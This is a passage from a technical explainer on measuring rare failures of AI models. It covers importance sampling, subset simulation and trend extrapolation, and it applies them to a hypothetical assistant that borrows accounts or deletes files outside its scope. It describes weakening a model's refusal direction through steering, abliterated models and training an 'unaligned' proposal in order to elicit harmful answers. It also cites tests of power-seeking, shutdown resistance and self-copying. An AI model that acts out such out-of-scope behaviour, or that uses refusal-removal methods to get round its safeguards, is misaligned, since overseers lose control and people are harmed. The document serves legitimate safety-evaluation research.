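Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected time to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per ten-hour flight. It is 114,155 years with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years.

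Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If an input arrives once a day in service and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. AI assistants are closer to this case than flight controls are, because evaluators can run thousands of copies at once, so cost matters more than time. At an assumed dollar per run, a test with no failures costs about $3,000 to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, $3 million for 1 in a million and $3 billion for 1 in a billion.

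Multiplying two failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose the assistant attempts an out-of-scope action in 1 of 1,000 tasks and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 out-of-scope actions. If they fail independently, both fail in one task in a million. Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for programs that separate teams write and that vote on each answer. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. An ambiguous permission that confuses the assistant could easily confuse the filter as well. The company has to measure how often the assistant and filter fail together, which takes as many runs as testing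 a single very reliable system.

Other evidence can help, such as a developer's good record with earlier products, a careful process or proofs about parts of the design, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it adds less than people expect. If a method has produced adequate systems ten times out of ten and we know nothing else about it, the probability that the next one will be adequate is $11/12$, or about 92%. Using that record as the prior for a long test with no failures improves the result, but not dramatically.

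Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject two ways engineers had read the argument. Some took it to mean that nobody should ask for numbers, and others used it to defend certification without them. Littlewood and Strigini write that they had never set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, because the claim that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. Faster computers had since made very large simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had shifted to the test equipment and to the oracle, the part that decides whether an output is correct (for the company, the grader).

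They also distinguish two claims that a safety argument can support. Testing gives evidence that the failure rate is below some value, while good design and proofs give evidence that a program has no fault of a certain kind. The second kind of evidence is hard to get for a language model that picks its words at random, but much more realistic for an ordinary program that checks permissions before any command reaches a server. If the company needs a rate far below 1 in 1,000, it may do better to remove the assistant's access to everything outside its scope and examine that small program thoroughly than to pay for another million runs.

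## Sampling failures more often than they occur

Direct testing takes many runs to find failures because nearly every run succeeds. Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects the result for the difference. The proposal can change which tasks the model receives, how the model answers them, or both.

### Reweighting the failures

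Let $z$ stand for everything that chance decides in a run, meaning the input and the output. Write $P(z)$ for its probability under the reference distribution and the original model, and $Q(z)$ for its probability under the proposal. The failure rate is

$$R=\sum_z P(z)f(z)=\sum_z Q(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\,f(z)=\operatorname{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[w(z)f(z)\big],\qquad w(z)=\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by $Q(z)$. The evaluators therefore draw $n$ runs from the proposal and average the weights of the ones that fail:

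$$\hat R_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(z_i)f(z_i).$$

If the proposal produces a particular failure 50 times as often as the original does, that failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. Each term has an expected value of $R$, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. Suppose 1% of the assistant's ordinary tasks involve a folder that another team shares. It steps out of scope in 9% of those tasks and in 0.01% of the others, which makes about 1 failure in 1,000 tasks overall. The evaluators have 3,000 runs and can choose how often a test task involves a shared folder:

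| Test tasks with a shared folder | Weight of a shared-folder task | Weight of any other task | Runs that fail | Standard error, failures per 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (ordinary sampling) | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 23% | 0.043 | 1.29 | 2.1% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 4.5% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 9.9 | 8.1% | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 99 | 8.9% | 1.8 |

The last design finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate. Only about 30 of its 3,000 tasks represent the other 99% of the assistant's work, and each of them counts 99 times. In 997 of 1,000 such tests, none of the 30 fails, and the estimate is around 0.9 per 1,000. In the other three, one fails and the estimate rises to about 34. The company will run the test only once, so it can't rely on these results averaging out to the true rate.

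The variance shows what a good proposal has to do:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{IS}})=\frac1n\left(\sum_z\frac{P(z)^2f(z)}{Q(z)}-R^2\right).$$

When $z$ determines whether the run fails, the ideal proposal is $Q^*(z)=P(z)f(z)/R$. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight then equals $R$, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run gives $R$ exactly. Evaluators can't build this proposal without already knowing $R$, but they can try to approximate it.

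Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If $r$ is the share of runs that fail under the proposal,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{IS}})=\frac{R^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first part is large when the proposal produces few failures. The second part contains $\chi^2$, the average squared relative error in the proposal's mix of failures, which is zero when that mix matches the original one. If half the proposal's runs fail and their mix matches the original one, a thousand runs give a relative standard error of 3.2%, however rare the failure originally is. Direct sampling would need about 10 million runs to reach the same error for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

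### Steering a model toward its failures

Angell and colleagues applied this to a model's answers to one fixed request. They use an altered copy of the model as the proposal and build it in four steps.

Activation steering can make a model less likely to refuse requests, without any training. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, on one set of requests that a safe model should refuse and another set of harmless ones. They then find the direction in which the average activations differ and weaken it while the model writes. A single number controls how strongly they weaken it.

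Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the original model would give. This matters because the weight of an answer is a product over its tokens:

$$w(o)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{M(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}{Q(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}.$$

Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 99% of the probability that the proposal gives it, the answer's weight is 0.13. At 95%, the weight is about 0.00004.

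The next two steps keep the weights from becoming too uneven. At each token, the researchers mix the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. Giving the original a share $\alpha$ limits the ratio for any one token to $1/\alpha$ and ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can. They can also switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Every ratio after that is 1, so the rest of the answer doesn't make the weights more uneven. Switching works if the opening decides the outcome, for example when a model that starts to comply keeps complying.

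That leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The researchers use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one within a given family. They generate answers with randomly chosen settings, grade them, and pick the combination $\phi$ that minimises

$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w(o_i)f(o_i)\log Q_\phi(o_i).$$

A combination does well if it makes harmful answers likely, especially those that the original model is most likely to give. The researchers used 10% of the requests to choose one combination for each model, then applied it to all the requests.

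They tested the method on the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment, drawing 1,000 answers per request from the proposal. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, with 500 samples needed to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. On all five models, the chosen settings had a lower error than fixed steering strengths. They also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. In these tests, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviour.

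The direct samples provide only a rough check on estimates of low probabilities, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The main comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answer in the direct sample, so researchers could not use it to detect an estimate that was far too high for one of those requests. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are much smaller than any the researchers could check.

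An independent check on the rewritten requests is more encouraging. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the wording with the highest estimated probability and sampled Llama-3.1-8B directly 100 times. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these wordings, compared with 11% of the original ones.

Steering requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator with only paid API access can't use it. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and conversations but did not test the extension. For the company's assistant, the servers' replies would cancel out of the weight, since a server responds to a given command the same way whichever model sent it. The assistant's own tokens would not cancel, and a 50-step task may contain many thousands of them.

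### Training the proposal without seeing a failure

Building or tuning a steered model requires examples of the behaviour, and there may be none for a failure that occurs once in 100 million runs. Iterative Unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, can start without an example. It trains the proposal by adjusting a copy of the model's weights.

The program uses a substitute score that gives some credit to runs that do not fail. In each round, the current proposal generates a batch of outputs. A training step then adjusts the proposal to raise this score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even. After the last round, the researchers draw fresh outputs, apply the real definition of failure and calculate the reweighted estimate.

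Their example is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes something. A score for the whole sequence is hard to write, but a score for issuing the delete command is easy. The easier score also rewards harmless attempts by agents without the permission, which wastes some runs. A score that is too narrow does more damage, because it can push the proposal toward one kind of failure and away from the rest.

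To check estimates as low as 1 in a billion, the researchers needed events whose probabilities they could find without direct sampling, which would take about 100 billion runs to measure a 1-in-a-billion event to within 10%. The event they mostly used was a chosen token appearing in a short output. The model calculates that token's probability at every position, whether or not it appears, so the researchers could work out an accurate reference value from ordinary outputs.

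The tests covered more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used for training. Smaller case studies covered events that combined several tokens and text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

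Efficient estimates can still be imprecise. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, averaged across events, was about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. An event with an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million could therefore easily have a true probability of 1 in 10 million. An estimate this uncertain is much better than none but too imprecise for most release decisions. The error measure also ignores the worst 5% of estimates. Yang and colleagues chose it because a few huge overestimates can dominate the mean squared error, and a finite set of repetitions may not include any of them.

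The events are also very different from an assistant's misconduct. Whether a token appears is unambiguous, the outputs in the largest set of tests were at most 50 tokens long, and the substitute score was closely related to the event. The company would have to devise a score for out-of-scope actions without knowing all the forms they take.

### Finding where in the input space failures concentrate

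Kim and colleagues changed the inputs instead, which requires no access to the model's internals. They used the cross-entropy method to learn which values in the blanks of their math templates cause most of the failures.

The first round fills every blank at random. The program collects the problems that the model gets wrong and makes the values in them more likely in the next round, counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight. It moves only a tenth of the way toward the new frequencies each round, so that a few chance failures don't have too much influence. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned proposal with uniform sampling, which contributes between 10% and 50% of the problems. With a 10% share, no problem can have a weight above 10. Angell's mixing doesn't limit a problem's overall weight in this way, because it works token by token and the ratios for each token multiply.

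The largest reduction in the number of problems needed for an equally narrow confidence interval was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most reductions were between one- and tenfold, and many were only a little above twofold. On another template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a failure rate of 2.59%, with the failures spread widely, and learning the proposal did not reduce the number of problems needed.

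These gains are somewhat overstated because they compare the best combinations of sample sizes found after the fact, whereas an evaluator has to choose them beforehand. The researchers also resampled from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem rather than generating new ones. This let them check the intervals against a billion resampled results, but they could not observe any error missing from the pool. The "five nines" in the title stand for 1 failure in 100,000, but the lowest failure rate they compare across models is about 25 in 100,000.

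Failures were also easier to target when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers. The 156-fold gain came from voting over 16 answers; with four, the gain was only 1.06-fold. The shared-folder example helps explain this. Kim and colleagues aim to sample each problem in proportion to its original probability times the model's chance of failing it. This is ideal if the model always or never fails a given problem. If the outcome is random, the best sampling weight is the original probability times the square root of the chance of failing.

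Shared-folder tasks account for 90% of the assistant's failures, so the first rule would make them 90% of the test. The table shows that this is no better than ordinary sampling. The square-root rule would make them 23% of the test, which is as precise as ordinary sampling with about six times as many runs. A majority vote reduces the randomness, which makes the two rules more similar. The company can't take a majority vote on whether its assistant deleted a file, so it should use the square-root rule.

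The method also needs at least a few failures to update the proposal. If the model gets one problem in a million wrong, a first round of 100,000 problems has a 90% chance of containing no failures, which would leave the proposal unchanged.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation is a way around this when failures have degrees. Instead of waiting for a one-in-a-thousand result, evaluators look for a one-in-ten result, then a one-in-ten result among those, and so on. Let $E_1$ be a mild event, $E_2$ a more severe one that can happen only when $E_1$ does, and so on up to the failure itself, $E_m$. By the definition of conditional probability,

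$$\Pr(E_m)=\Pr(E_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(E_j\mid E_{j-1}).$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. Eshra and colleagues built RareTrap on this idea and used it to measure excessive length and repetition. At each stage, the program sets the next threshold so that 10% of the current answers pass, rather than using thresholds chosen in advance.

The harder part is finding more prompts that pass the current threshold. RareTrap uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a distribution in small steps. The method starts from the prompts that passed and slightly changes the random numbers used to generate each one. If the answer to the new prompt also passes, the chain moves to that prompt; otherwise it stays at the old one. A separate acceptance rule keeps the prompts in the proportions set by the reference distribution.

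For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The run went as follows:

| Level | New prompts | Answers in the sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | Any length | The longest 10% had at least 878 tokens |
| 2 | 900 | At least 878 tokens | The longest 10% had at least 1,719 |
| 3 | 900 | At least 1,719 tokens | The longest 10% had at least 8,118 |
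| 4 | 900 | At least 8,118 tokens | 33.5% had at least 20,000 |

Each of the three later levels reuses the 100 prompts that passed and adds 900, so the run took 3,700 evaluations in all. The estimate is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335=0.000335,$$

or 3.35 in 10,000. A direct test with 3,700 prompts would have found one such answer on average.

Prompts from the same chain resemble one another, which increases the error of the estimate. If all the prompts in the table were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 103,000 prompts to match it, 28 times as many as this method. If the resemblance made the 1,000 prompts at each later level only as informative as 200 independent ones, the error would rise to 33%, and direct sampling would need seven times as many prompts to match it.

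For the proprietary models, the measured failure rate depends on the provider's service as well as the model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the reference prompts, and the blocked share fell to about 30% by the fourth level. These models also ran with the provider's usual random sampling, so their estimates, unlike those for the open-weight models, reflect randomness in the answers as well as in the prompts.

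Eshra and colleagues checked accuracy only where direct sampling was feasible. In four configurations, two for each behaviour, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. They also warn that ties can bias the estimate, since many answers may have the same length. The method can also stall. In a run on Qwen3-14B with fewer random numbers behind each prompt, two consecutive thresholds were both 275 tokens, and the paper lists no estimate after 5,500 evaluations.

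Length is an almost perfect severity score because an answer must pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. Out-of-scope actions don't always happen in a fixed order. The evaluators might raise an assistant's score when it searches for another account, again when it tests the account's password, and again when it uses the account. An assistant that misreads its scope and deletes the wrong file would skip all of these stages, so the first threshold could discard the tasks in which that happens.

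### When the proposal misses a mechanism

Suppose the assistant exceeds its scope in two unrelated ways, by borrowing another account and by misreading that scope. Each happens in 1 of 10,000 tasks, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The evaluators have examples only of borrowed accounts. They build a proposal that produces this failure in half of its runs, each with a weight of 0.0002, and almost never produces the misreading failure.

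In 1,000 runs, about 500 end with a borrowed account. The estimated rate is $500\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000. The true rate is twice the estimate, well outside that interval. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the estimate.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in almost every test. Suppose the proposal misreads its scope in one run per million, and each such run has a weight of 100. A test of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of containing one, which would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10. The average over all possible tests is exactly the true rate, 2 in 10,000, but 999 tests in 1,000 give about half that. If the proposal can never misread its scope, the average is also too low.

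Including some runs from the original distribution limits how much a single run can raise the estimate. If these make up 10% of the runs, the largest possible weight is about 10, so a misread scope would raise the estimate to around 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10. A misread scope would still be easy to miss, since only 100 of the 1,000 runs would come from the original distribution.

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, which evaluators can calculate from the weights of the failing runs:

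$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal and approaches one if a single weight dominates. In the example it is 500, the best possible value, until a misread scope appears, when it drops to about one. A low value means the estimate depends on a handful of runs. A high value doesn't rule out failures the test didn't produce, so Yang and colleagues caution against treating it as proof of coverage.

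Repeating the test with the same proposal will usually reproduce the same mistake, so the evaluators should build a second proposal in another way, for example from different incidents or with a different substitute score. They should compare the transcripts as well as the estimates, because two wrong estimates can agree. If the second proposal finds only misread scopes, it gives the same estimate as the first, 1 in 10,000, but the transcripts would show that the two proposals found different kinds of failure. A new test that draws half its runs from each proposal would find both kinds and give the correct estimate of 2 in 10,000.

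The evaluators can also test the method where failures are common enough to count directly. An older version of the assistant that fails in 1 of 100 tasks would produce about 30 failures in 3,000 ordinary runs. The evaluators can check whether the reweighted estimate agrees with that directly counted rate, and whether sampling from the proposal produces every kind of failure seen in the ordinary runs. Agreement would support the method at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but it may not carry over to a newer assistant, whose remaining failures may be rarer and have different causes.

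Ordinary runs also limit how much a proposal could have missed. By the rule of three, if 30,000 of them contain no failure of a kind that the proposal doesn't reach, the missed kinds together have a rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Importance sampling can measure the failure rate from a known mechanism with far fewer runs than direct testing, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to rule out an unknown mechanism. Any claim of a failure rate much below the bound from ordinary runs assumes that the proposal reaches every important mechanism.

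### Why a search for failures gives no rate

A red team might make 400 attempts and get the assistant to fail in 12 of them. This 3% rate measures the team's success at causing failures. A more skilled team could reach 10% with the same assistant, and the first team might do better once it has noticed which attempts nearly worked.

Reweighting can't correct this because the evaluators don't know $Q(z)$. They would need the probability that this team, with its experience up to that moment, would write each task. An automated search has the same problem if it keeps the most promising of many candidates without tracking how likely it was to arrive at them. Many failures may also have had no chance of being found.

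An adaptive sampler can reuse its draws in the final estimate if the probability of each draw is known. The program of Kim and colleagues meets this condition, even though it changes its proposal distribution after every round.

Evaluators with access to the model's token probabilities could add up the probabilities of the failing answers they had found for one prompt. The total is a valid lower bound on the elicitation probability, but it is useless for long answers because any particular wording is so unlikely. A specific sequence of 200 tokens, each with a 50% probability, occurs about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. Most of the elicitation probability comes from failing answers with other wordings that nobody has found.

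Search is still the natural first step because it finds the mechanisms that cause failures. The evaluators can then write a sampler that produces tasks with those mechanisms at known probabilities. They need to draw a fresh sample for the estimate and leave out the failures they found while searching.

### Comparing the methods

Two other methods deal with chance in a model's output. *Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to explore outputs with extreme values of a numerical score. Its experiments scored the readability of stories from a model trained on simple children's tales. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, probably because small changes to a text rarely lead from one isolated kind of failure to another.

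Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the other method in *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial outputs in parallel, dropping some and copying others. The "twist" is a function that guides this selection toward the rare event. Eshra and colleagues list the work among methods for random generation but don't discuss its requirements or results.

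| Method | Access needed | Source of chance | Rarity validated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Answers to a fixed request | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights, and a substitute score suitable for training | Outputs for a fixed prompt | 1 in a billion, for chosen tokens in small models |
| Dorman and colleagues | A numerical score for each output | Outputs of the model | No examples found below about 1 in 100,000 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues |
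| Liu and colleagues | Not given by Eshra and colleagues | Outputs of the model | Not given by Eshra and colleagues |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers only, plus templates with known solutions | Details of the problem, and the answers that enter the vote | About 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Answers only, plus a severity score | Generated prompts, and also answers for the proprietary models | Only rates that direct sampling could check, in four configurations |

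None of these tests involved an assistant working through a long task with real tools. Changing the mix of tasks is the most practical option for the company, because it controls the tasks and knows how often it draws each kind. It could draw half of 10,000 runs from ordinary work and half from the task families, weighted by how often each mechanism occurs in ordinary work.

If the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no failure outside the listed mechanisms, the rate of such failures is below 0.74 in 1,000 with 97.5% confidence. To show that the total failure rate is within its limit of 1 in 1,000, the company must then show, also with 97.5% confidence, that the listed mechanisms contribute no more than 0.26 in 1,000. The two bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. Better sampling from the families can tighten the second bound but not the first, which requires more ordinary runs.

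## Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

Extrapolation can estimate how often a failure happens without producing one, which importance sampling and subset simulation can't do. Evaluators measure something that changes steadily as failures get rarer, fit a trend to the range they can observe, and extend it to rarer failures. A test of 1,000 inputs can then yield a forecast for 100,000, but the test can't show that the trend continues that far.

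### A line through the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues forecast how high the elicitation probability of the worst input will be when a model receives many more inputs than anyone has tested. They begin by estimating the elicitation probability $p$ of each input in a small evaluation set and converting it into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 0.0001 becomes −2.22 and 0.001 becomes −1.93. The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a straight line through the scores cannot predict a probability above 1.

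They then take the ten highest scores and note what share of the inputs score at least that high. In a set of 1,000, the share is 0.1% for the top input and 1% for the tenth. Writing $S(\psi)$ for the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, they fit a straight line by least squares:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one input in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(\psi_n)=1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives

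$$-\ln n=a\psi_n+b,\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints $\ln n-b$ in the last step, which doesn't follow from the step before.) To get back to a probability, we undo the score:

$$-\ln p_n=e^{-\psi_n}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor, $10^{1/a}$, which is less than 1.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 tasks. The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. Taking off another quarter for each further factor of ten gives the forecast:

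| Number of tasks | $-\ln p_n$ | Elicitation probability that one task in this number reaches | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 tasks should fail about 2% of the time, 20 times the highest failure probability in the test. If the evaluators had extended $\ln p$ instead of the score, they would have forecast 10% for 100,000 tasks and an impossible 1,000% for ten million.

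Small errors in the measured values can change the forecast a lot. If the top 0.1% had reached 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 tasks would be 0.6%, and if they had reached 0.002, it would be 5.9%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it less variable, but the ten points still cover only one factor of ten, and the forecast extends the line by two more factors of ten.

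The worst task can also exceed the forecast by chance, even if the line is exactly right. On average, one task in 100,000 exceeds the forecast level, so a batch of 100,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. To find a level that the worst task has a 95% chance of staying below, the evaluators have to read the line at about 19.5 times the batch size, which gives 7% in this example.

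The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard forms, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail because of an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. They suggest that drawing more inputs in search of the worst one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it holds, and they leave testing whether another of the three forms fits better to later work.

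The forecast is also for the worst task, while the company's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is on the average rate. On the line in the example, the top 0.1% of tasks together add only about 3 failures per million tasks to that average. The worst task still matters if the company runs it every night or somebody is looking for it.

### How the forecasts did

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each query would be answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before training as assistants). They then repeatedly drew an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries, used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the actual highest.

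The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, but by the calculation above, a perfectly placed line would be too low 63% of the time. Their method therefore leans toward overestimates, which are better than underestimates in a safety test.

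The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude at most, the others must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these larger errors probably don't matter, because the plotted probabilities go down to around $10^{-40}$, and nobody needs to distinguish $10^{-30}$ from $10^{-34}$.

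The probabilities are so small because most of these tests used stand-ins for harmful output. In the worst-query test, the stand-in was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. The researchers could compute this in a single pass, without sampling answers. But the model could reveal the same information in many other sentences, which this probability leaves out. Another stand-in was the probability of a key word, given the beginning of the sentence.

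A smaller experiment was more realistic. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 if failures were scarce, and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. In forecasts for up to 10,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. The average absolute difference in probability was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. When the worst query in the evaluation set had an elicitation probability below 0.5 and the worst later query exceeded 0.5, the forecast was above 0.5 three times out of four. A developer who assumed that the worst query so far would remain the worst would have missed all of these cases.

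The method also worked on choices that involved no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In forecasts of the worst prompt for a single question, the method had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions. A model's choice between two options may differ from what it does with real tools.

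The paper's forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond their evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, because that is only a short extension on a logarithmic plot. But they had no data in that range, and the forecast would be wrong if the line bent there.

The number of runs needed to compute the scores is a more immediate problem for the company. To tell an elicitation probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.001, its evaluators would need around 10,000 runs of a task, or 10 million runs for 1,000 tasks. A task with no failures has no usable score, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs unlikely to be among the top ten, or estimating the probabilities by importance sampling.

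Angell and colleagues took up the second suggestion. They took their estimates for the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used a random 30% to predict the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of the evaluation requests with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$\Pr(W_n>\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were close to the results at several thresholds. This is good evidence that probabilities measured on one set of requests can predict the worst case in another, and the failures were outputs that a judge scored as harmful, rather than a fixed sentence. But the random split put rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, so the test covered new wordings of familiar requests. A random split of tasks within families has the same weakness.

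Their formula doesn't extrapolate, either. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation requests exceeds a threshold, it predicts that no later request ever will. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of requests above the threshold is still 1.3 in 1,000. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 new requests would have a 73% chance of containing at least one.

### Working back from a less safe model

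In a May 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate a different trend, starting from a model in which the failure is common and working back toward the safe one. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the numbers a model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Their safe model was Qwen 3 4B, and the unsafe one was an "abliterated" version of it, which lacks the internal direction responsible for refusals.

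At every token, the program mixes the logits $\ell$ of the two models:

$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the unsafe model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the safe one. The program starts at 0.95 and moves toward the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers to the same harmful request at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then moves back toward the safe model, sampling more answers at each step, up to 100, until it reaches a step where none comply. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly with $\alpha$ over this range, so they fit a line and extend it to $\alpha=1$.

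Suppose a request gets harmful answers 40% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of four per 0.1, so the forecast for the safe model, at $\alpha=1$, is 0.04%. This assumes that the rate keeps falling by the same factor between 0.7 and 1, where nobody has measured it. If it fell by a factor of eight per 0.1 there, the true rate would be 0.005%, and if it fell by a factor of two, the true rate would be 0.3%.

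Pernice and Aranguri report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They took the requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested how well each method could pick out the ones with at least one harmful answer in 100,000. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random request that got a harmful answer than to a random one that never did.

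This measures how well the estimates rank requests, so the result would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and it doesn't show that the company could trust a forecast of 4 in 10,000. The stopping rule could also push the estimates up. At a step where the true rate is 1%, 100 samples contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the program then leaves the step out. Otherwise, it records a rate of at least 1%.

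The method also beat a basic form of importance sampling that used the abliterated model as the proposal. The comparison doesn't show whether the method would beat the tuned proposals of Angell and colleagues.

Pernice and Aranguri caution that evaluators need a second model in which the failure is more common, and that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. For the second model, the company could use an earlier version of its assistant, from before the safety training. The method would work with any test that ends in pass or fail, including a check of the server logs after a long task, but the published experiments covered only single answers from one small model.

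### Extrapolating inside the model

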